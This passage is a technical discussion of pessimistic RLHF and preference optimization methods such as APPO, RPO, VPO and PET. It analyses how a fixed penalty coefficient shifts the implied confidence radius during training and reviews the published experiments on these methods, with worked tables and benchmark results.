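The best coefficient now shrinks like N^(−1/3), and so does the bound. The earlier derivation gives 1/√N for the same method because it also includes the penalty the adversary incurs. Bellman errors are harder to handle because the target of the fit changes with the policy, so this calculation alone does not improve the bound of Cheng and colleagues. But it shows that a slower published rate is weak evidence that a penalty performs worse than a limit.

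Like FREEHAND, the method of Cheng and colleagues evaluates a policy relative to the one that collected the data, but Zhan and colleagues point out that Cheng's method does so for robustness. Cheng and colleagues prove that their method improves on the data-collecting policy over a wide range of coefficients, but it needs a well-chosen coefficient to compete with the best covered policy. The regret bound for preferences is similar. When the comparison policy is the baseline, only the term λζ remains, so any sufficiently small coefficient guarantees a policy at most slightly worse than the baseline. However, a coefficient that is too small gives a poor guarantee against better policies.

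## How a fixed coefficient behaves during training

A regret bound applies to the policy that training has produced. During training, the policy changes, the dataset may grow, and the code may rescale the rewards. Each of these alters the radius that a fixed λ implies.

The effect of a fixed λ depends on the kind of training. FREEHAND's relaxed version and APPO alternate between updating the reward and updating the policy. The worst-case reward changes each round, so a fixed λ gives a different implied radius each round. RPO and VPO instead minimize one combined loss over the language model's weights. They have a single implied radius, which is set by the final policy and reward, and the developer can measure it only when training ends.

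### Drift as the policy moves

In the quadratic approximation for linear rewards, the implied radius is s_π²/(2λ²N). The table shows a policy moving away from the baseline, with N = 1,000 comparisons and λ fixed at 0.0158. This coefficient gives a radius of 2 when the coverage norm s_π is 1.

| Coverage norm | Implied radius | Deduction with fixed λ | Deduction with ζ = 2 | λ needed for ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
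| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.0079 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.0158 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.253 | 0.126 | 0.0316 |
| 4 | 32 | 1.012 | 0.253 | 0.0632 |

The deduction is the difference between the policy's relative value under r̂ and under the worst-case reward. The fixed coefficient deducts half as much as the hard limit does when the norm is 0.5, and four times as much when the norm is 4.

The drift is usually in this direction because training often starts from the baseline policy, whose norm is zero. At that point the adversary cannot improve its objective by moving away from r̂, so the first updates nearly match those of ordinary RLHF. Pessimism becomes strong only after the policy has moved into poorly covered regions.

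If the players converge to a saddle point, the drift stops there, and the final policy is optimal for the final radius. But large training runs often stop when the budget runs out, and the version of APPO analyzed in theory returns the average of the policies from all rounds, so earlier rounds also affect the result.

The regret bound for such an average still holds despite the drift. Apart from the learner's own optimization error, each round satisfies the sharper bound from the previous section, with ζ* equal to that round's implied radius, and this bound is never weaker than the general one for a fixed coefficient. But a developer who chose λ to get a radius of 2 may get that radius in only one round.

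### One radius at the end of training

With a combined loss, the final radius depends on λ, but also on how far the learner chooses to move. Suppose a policy moves away from the baseline in a single direction, so that its norm s measures the distance. Let its estimated relative value be 0.3s and its KL penalty 0.15s². With N = 1,000, the learner maximizes

0.3s − s²/(2λN) − 0.15s².

| λ | KL penalty | Final norm | Final radius |
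|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0158 | 0.15s² | 0.83 | 1.4 |
| 0.0079 | 0.15s² | 0.70 | 4.0 |
| 0.0158 | 0.075s² | 1.41 | 4.0 |

If the policy were fixed, halving λ would quadruple the radius. Here it multiplies the radius by 2.9, because the learned policy stays closer to the baseline when the adversary is stronger. Halving the KL weight has the same effect on the radius with λ unchanged, because the policy moves farther from the baseline. Retuning the KL weight of RPO or VPO therefore also changes the confidence set.

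Without a KL penalty, λ would affect how far the policy moves in this example but not the final radius. The learner would move until the worst-case reward assigned no value to the direction, and the excess loss of that reward is 45 for any λ.

### More data and rescaled rewards

With λ fixed, the implied radius shrinks like 1/N if the policy stays the same as more comparisons of the same kind arrive. For a policy with norm 1, the radius falls from 2 at 1,000 comparisons to 0.5 at 4,000, and keeping it at 2 would require halving λ.

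With a fixed coefficient, the implied radius shrinks as the dataset grows if the loss is summed, but grows if the loss is averaged. RPO is an example of the second case. It has λ = 1/(ηN), so the implied radius is s_π²η²N/2, and with η fixed, four times the data makes the radius four times as large.

In online training, new comparisons often come from the current policy. They add the most information about the responses this policy produces, so its coverage norm can fall while N rises. The standard error s_π/√N includes both effects. For a fixed λ, the implied radius is proportional to the square of this standard error.

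Rescaling the reward has a similar effect. If the code multiplies the reward by c before computing the policy's value but leaves the likelihood alone, the adversary minimizes c·g_π(r) + λΔL(r), which is equivalent to using the coefficient λ/c. The implied radius is c² times as large, so doubling the rewards increases a radius of 2 to 8. Rescaling has no such effect under a hard limit, because the reward function that minimizes g_π over the confidence set also minimizes c·g_π.

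Many reinforcement learning programs divide rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation. If that estimate halves during training, c doubles and the implied radius quadruples, even if the policy and the data stay the same. The developer can avoid this by normalizing the whole adversarial objective, including the penalty, or by multiplying λ by c.

### Logging the excess loss

All of these changes affect the excess loss of the current reward, L(r) − L(r̂). To track it, the developer keeps a copy of r̂, evaluates both reward functions on the full preference dataset at regular intervals, and records the difference. If the adversary has solved its problem for the current policy, this difference is the implied radius. For the earlier table, the recorded values would be 0.5, 2, 8 and 32 while the coefficient stayed at 0.0158.

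The relative value of the policy under both reward functions is worth logging too, because it shows whether the adversary has kept up. Let D = g_π(r̂) − g_π(r) be the deduction. A reward function that solves the penalized problem must have an objective no higher than that of r̂, so

D ≥ λΔL(r).

This inequality holds for any reward class. If the logged values violate it, the current reward is a worse solution to the adversary's problem than r̂, and its excess loss is not the implied radius. In the quadratic approximation, the deduction is D = 2λΔL(r), so at an excess loss of 8 with λ = 0.0158, D should be about 0.25. A much smaller value suggests that the policy has changed faster than the reward network could adapt.

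In methods with a combined loss, such as RPO and VPO, the excess loss starts high and falls during training. These methods represent the reward through the policy, as β·log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt, so all responses to a prompt have equal rewards at the start, when π equals π_ref. If an adversary is instead initialized at r̂, the excess loss starts at zero and rises. Stopping early therefore leaves the excess loss above the radius that the coefficient implies in the first case and below it in the second.

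To keep the radius constant, a schedule must keep λ proportional to the standard error of the current policy's relative value, multiplied by any factor c that the code applies to the reward. A schedule based only on the number of comparisons would lower λ as data arrive, even though λ may need to rise if the policy's norm is growing. AdvPO's closed form tracks the norm directly for a linear last layer, while dual ascent tracks the excess loss without computing a norm.

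### The KL coefficient in proximal policy optimization

Reinforcement learning researchers met the same problem with a different penalty. Trust region policy optimization (2015) limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies at each update, although the theory behind it suggests a penalty instead. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) explain that it is hard to find one coefficient that works across different problems, or even within one problem, because its characteristics change during learning.

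"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" tested an adaptive rule that sets a target for the KL divergence. After each policy update, the rule halves the penalty coefficient if the measured divergence is below the target divided by 1.5, and doubles it if the divergence is above 1.5 times the target. The experiment covered seven simulated robotics tasks with three random seeds each. Scores were scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1.

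| Method | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed coefficient | 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |
| Adaptive coefficient | targets 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
| Clipped objective | ranges 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |

The best adaptive setting beat the best fixed one by only 0.02, and fixed coefficients from 1 to 10 gave similar scores. The argument against a fixed coefficient was sound in principle, but the experiment gives little reason to think that a well-tuned one performs much worse than an adaptive one. Instead of either penalty, the paper's preferred method was a clipped objective, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction.

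In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) adapted the KL coefficient during training. Their rule changes the coefficient in proportion to the gap between the measured KL divergence and its target, by at most 2% per update. In the earlier table, the coefficient must rise eightfold as the norm grows from 0.5 to 4, which would take 105 updates at the 2% limit and three with the doubling rule.

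More recent evidence is inconclusive. In a 2026 comparison by Beigi and colleagues, an adaptive multiplier and a fixed weight gave nearly the same results. All these rules also control something other than the fit to preference data. Holding the KL divergence steady limits how far the policy can move, but two policies with the same divergence can have very different coverage norms, so the implied radius can still drift.

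### RPO on two Zephyr models

The papers on RPO, VPO and the more recent pessimistic reward fine-tuning do not report an implied radius or compare a fixed coefficient with a fixed radius. Their experiments can still show whether a coefficient chosen in advance works in practice, and their settings allow rough estimates of the radius.

Liu and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters each. They trained the "beta" model for one epoch on UltraFeedback, which has roughly 60,000 prompts, and the "gemma" model for two epochs on a mixture of about 7,000 comparisons. For each model, they compared RPO with DPO and kept all other settings the same. RPO's extra term is an imitation loss, which raises the probability of the responses that annotators preferred.

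The paper sets η = 0.005 for both models after comparing the loss on validation data, but it does not show results for other values. Validation loss is a questionable way to choose η because it measures predictions on pairs like those in the training data, where the reward is best known, while pessimism is meant to protect against errors elsewhere.

The same η can imply different radii in different runs. With an averaged loss, λ = 1/(ηN) is about 0.0033 for the beta model and 0.029 for the gemma model. In the quadratic approximation, these values imply radii of 0.76s_π² and 0.09s_π², so for the same coverage norm, the radius would be nearly nine times as large in the beta run. The KL weights also differ, at 0.01 and 0.05, which changes how far each policy moves.

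Even this estimate assumes that 0.005 is η as the formula defines it. The imitation loss has weight ηβ in the RPO objective. If 0.005 was the whole weight in the code, then η was 0.5 and 0.1, and the formula gives radii of about 7,600s_π² and 35s_π². Measuring the excess loss would avoid this uncertainty. Liu and colleagues already had a DPO model trained on the same data, which they could have used as an approximate r̂.

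| Measure | RPO, beta | DPO, beta | RPO, gemma | DPO, gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head win rate | 56.0% | 44.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| MT-Bench score, out of 10 | 7.38 | 7.28 | 7.92 | 7.69 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 23.3% | 21.2% | 15.5% | 15.4% |

GPT-4 was the judge for all three measures. The head-to-head rates come from 150 examples per model, so their standard error is about 4 percentage points, and neither lead is conclusive on its own. All the differences favor RPO, but some are very small.

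Liu and colleagues also found that preferred responses kept a higher probability under RPO than under DPO, which they interpret as a sign of less overoptimization. But the imitation loss directly raises these probabilities, so this result would be expected even if the worst-case reward had no effect.

A further experiment on mathematics, reasoning and coding used an imitation loss divided by the number of tokens in the response, with a weight of 0.2 and β = 0.5. This corresponds to η = 0.002 for a 200-token response and η = 0.008 for a 50-token response, so the same coefficient gave the shorter response four times as much weight. RPO scored 49.9% on grade-school mathematics problems, against 45.3% for DPO, but the two were nearly equal on the harder science questions, at 49.8% and 50.0%.

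### VPO on bandits and science questions

Mei and colleagues first tested VPO on two small synthetic problems. One has ten responses with random rewards between 0 and 1. The other has 50 responses whose rewards are linear in ten features that depend on a two-dimensional context. They averaged the results over 50 runs and compared VPO with a method that uses the maximum-likelihood reward.

When trained on fixed datasets, VPO and the maximum-likelihood method both improved with more data, and VPO had the smaller shortfall at every size tested. The online version of VPO is optimistic, meaning that it encourages exploration by favoring reward functions under which some policy does well. With a suitable α, it had slightly more regret than the maximum-likelihood method during the first 100 iterations and less in the long run.

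A fixed α on the summed loss would produce this pattern, since the implied radius shrinks like 1/N and exploration fades as comparisons accumulate. But exploration hurts performance at first under almost any schedule, so the pattern is weak evidence about the radius. The ten-response problem would have suited a direct test, because it is small enough to solve with a hard limit as well.

The main offline experiment used ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Mei and colleagues paired each correct answer with three wrong ones and trained two Llama 2 chat models and a Flan-T5 model for 3,000 steps. They tried values of α from 0.01 to 10 and reported results for α = 1. VPO was more accurate than DPO and IPO, another preference method, on all three models. DPO's accuracy fell significantly after 1,000 steps, but VPO's did not.

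The training split has about 1,100 questions, which make about 3,400 pairs. The theorem's choice α = √N would then be 58, well outside the range tested. If the code averages the loss, as deep learning code usually does, the equivalent value is 1/58, or 0.017, which is inside the range. The paper does not specify whether the code sums or averages the loss, so the chosen α = 1 is either 58 times too small or 58 times too large by the theorem's standard.

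The experiment also provides little evidence about pessimism toward unfamiliar responses. Its calibration policy, which acts as the baseline, always gives the correct answer, so VPO's extra term trains the model directly on correct answers. This could explain the stability even if the worst-case reward played no role. The implied radius, however, would have been easy to estimate. The correct answer wins every comparison, so for a flexible model the excess loss is nearly the whole preference loss.

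### A coefficient that decays with training steps

Mei and colleagues lowered the coefficient during one of the online experiments, in which a small language model learned to summarize Reddit posts while a larger model judged pairs of its summaries. They set the coefficient to α/√(1 + training steps), with α = 0.01 or 0.1. This is an inverse square root decay, although they describe it as exponential, and it reduces the coefficient by a factor of 71 over 5,000 steps.

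Whether this holds the radius steady depends on how the amount of data changes during training. Suppose the loss is an average over all N comparisons so far, and N grows in proportion to the number of steps. The implied radius is then proportional to s_π²α²N/(steps), so the growth in N cancels the decay and the radius changes only with the coverage norm. On a fixed dataset, the same schedule would shrink the radius by a factor of 5,000.

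The win rate against the initial model fluctuated more with VPO than with online DPO, and the fluctuations were smaller for the smaller α. In the final comparison with online DPO, the larger α did better. This result supports using some exploration, but the experiment has no run with a constant coefficient, so it doesn't show whether decaying the coefficient helped.

A second online experiment split UltraFeedback into four parts, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on the first, and then ran three iterations of VPO on the rest. VPO's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates after each iteration were 22.5%, 21.8% and 22.2%, compared with 20.5%, 22.1% and 22.2% for DPO. VPO was ahead after the first iteration but not after the second or third. Mei and colleagues list adaptive rules for choosing α as future work.

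### Pessimistic reward fine-tuning

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) proposed PET, which, unlike RPO and VPO, produces a separate reward model. PET fine-tunes an ordinary reward model to give low relative scores to a best-of-n sampling policy while still fitting the preferences. This policy draws n responses from a fixed language model and outputs the one with the highest reward. A second stage then trains a new policy on the pessimistic reward.

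PET has an alternating form because each change to the reward also changes which response best-of-n sampling selects. Xu and colleagues show that the gradient can leave out this change in selection, because the sampling rule is already optimal within its class for any reward. PET is therefore stochastic gradient descent on one combined objective, and it has one implied radius if it converges.

Xu and colleagues kept the penalty weight at 10 for the one epoch of training, with no schedule, and did not compare other values. They say they set its inverse to 0.1 following the original DPO paper. In DPO, however, 0.1 is the weight of the KL term, which has different units and a different purpose.

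The paper defines the preference loss as a sum, but its algorithm and theorem treat it as an average, so λ = 10/N. With about 93,000 training comparisons in the summarization dataset, the implied radius is about 465s_π², an average excess loss of only 0.005s_π² per comparison. Xu and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model's prediction loss is as low as the original's, but give no figures. For a policy with norm 1, their report could be consistent with a total excess loss of 465, because the average would rise by only 0.005, which is easy to miss.

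The actual excess loss may also be much smaller. PET starts at the fitted reward and takes one pass over the data with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸, so training may stop long before the penalty balances the adversary's gain. In that case, the training length and learning rate limit the pessimism more than the coefficient does.

The experiments used models with 1 billion parameters. For summarization, another language model judged how often the output was better than a human-written summary:

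| Policy | Ordinary reward | Pessimistic reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 | 28.4% | 38.2% |
| Best of 64 | 32.0% | 39.2% |
| Best of 128 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 40.2% | 36.0% |
| PPO without a KL penalty | 7.2% | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, PPO exploited the ordinary reward and produced poor summaries, but it did well on the pessimistic reward (last row), even though its KL divergence from the reference model reached 114. PET clearly made the reward harder to exploit. Its advantage over ordinary PPO with a KL penalty was much smaller, at 40.8% against 40.2%, although judges preferred PET's summaries in 57.2% of direct comparisons.

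PET's theory does not cover this success. PET trained its reward against best-of-64 sampling, which can move at most 3.2 nats of KL divergence from the model it samples from, and its theorem covers only policies of this type. The PPO policy moved much farther, and nothing ensures that the fine-tuned reward is still the worst plausible one for it. The implied radius of the first stage therefore does not describe the policy that the second stage returns.

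The paper also tested RPO on its own tasks, following the original implementation. RPO won 34.0% of comparisons with human summaries, while DPO won 38.8%. On a task that rewards positive movie reviews, RPO scored 93.5 and DPO 95.0. Liu and colleagues found the opposite order on the Zephyr models. A coefficient tuned for one dataset may not suit another, but the smaller models and different tasks could also explain the reversal.

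### APPO's sweep on Meta-World

A likelihood penalty becomes gradually more pessimistic as the policy moves. Because APPO penalizes distance from r̂ instead of excess loss, its adversary can jump from r̂ to the edge of the class when the policy crosses the coverage threshold.

Kang and Oh tested APPO on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, with 500 or 1,000 labeled pairs of 25-step segments. Their practical version minimizes

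λ × (adversarial term) + (distance from r̂),

so λ now multiplies the adversarial term and a larger value means more pessimism, the reverse of its role in the theory. They used λ = 0.03 in the main experiments. Its inverse is 33, but one cannot compare this with the theory's coverage threshold directly, because the code averages the adversarial term over single steps while the theory sums it over a trajectory.

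In a sweep of λ, APPO learned successfully over a wide range of values, though tuning improved its performance. This suggests that the method does not need a precise coefficient. The excess loss may still have drifted substantially during training, because APPO never limits the likelihood and the final success rates don't rule out such drift.

Results with the default value varied greatly between tasks. The main baseline, called MR, uses the same reward model but a standard offline learning algorithm without an adversary. These are the success rates with 500 labeled pairs, averaged over five seeds:

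| Task | APPO | MR |
|---|---|---|
| Press a button behind a wall | 64.3% | 0.3% |
| Turn a dial | 81.0% | 61.4% |
| Open a drawer | 87.7% | 98.0% |
| Sweep an object | 26.8% | 87.0% |

Across all tasks and both label counts, APPO's average rank was 2.1 and MR's was 2.3. APPO and MR differ in more than their pessimism, so a poor choice of λ may not be the cause of the failures on the sweeping task. Tuning λ separately for that task, while logging the distance from r̂, would show whether the adversary was too strong.
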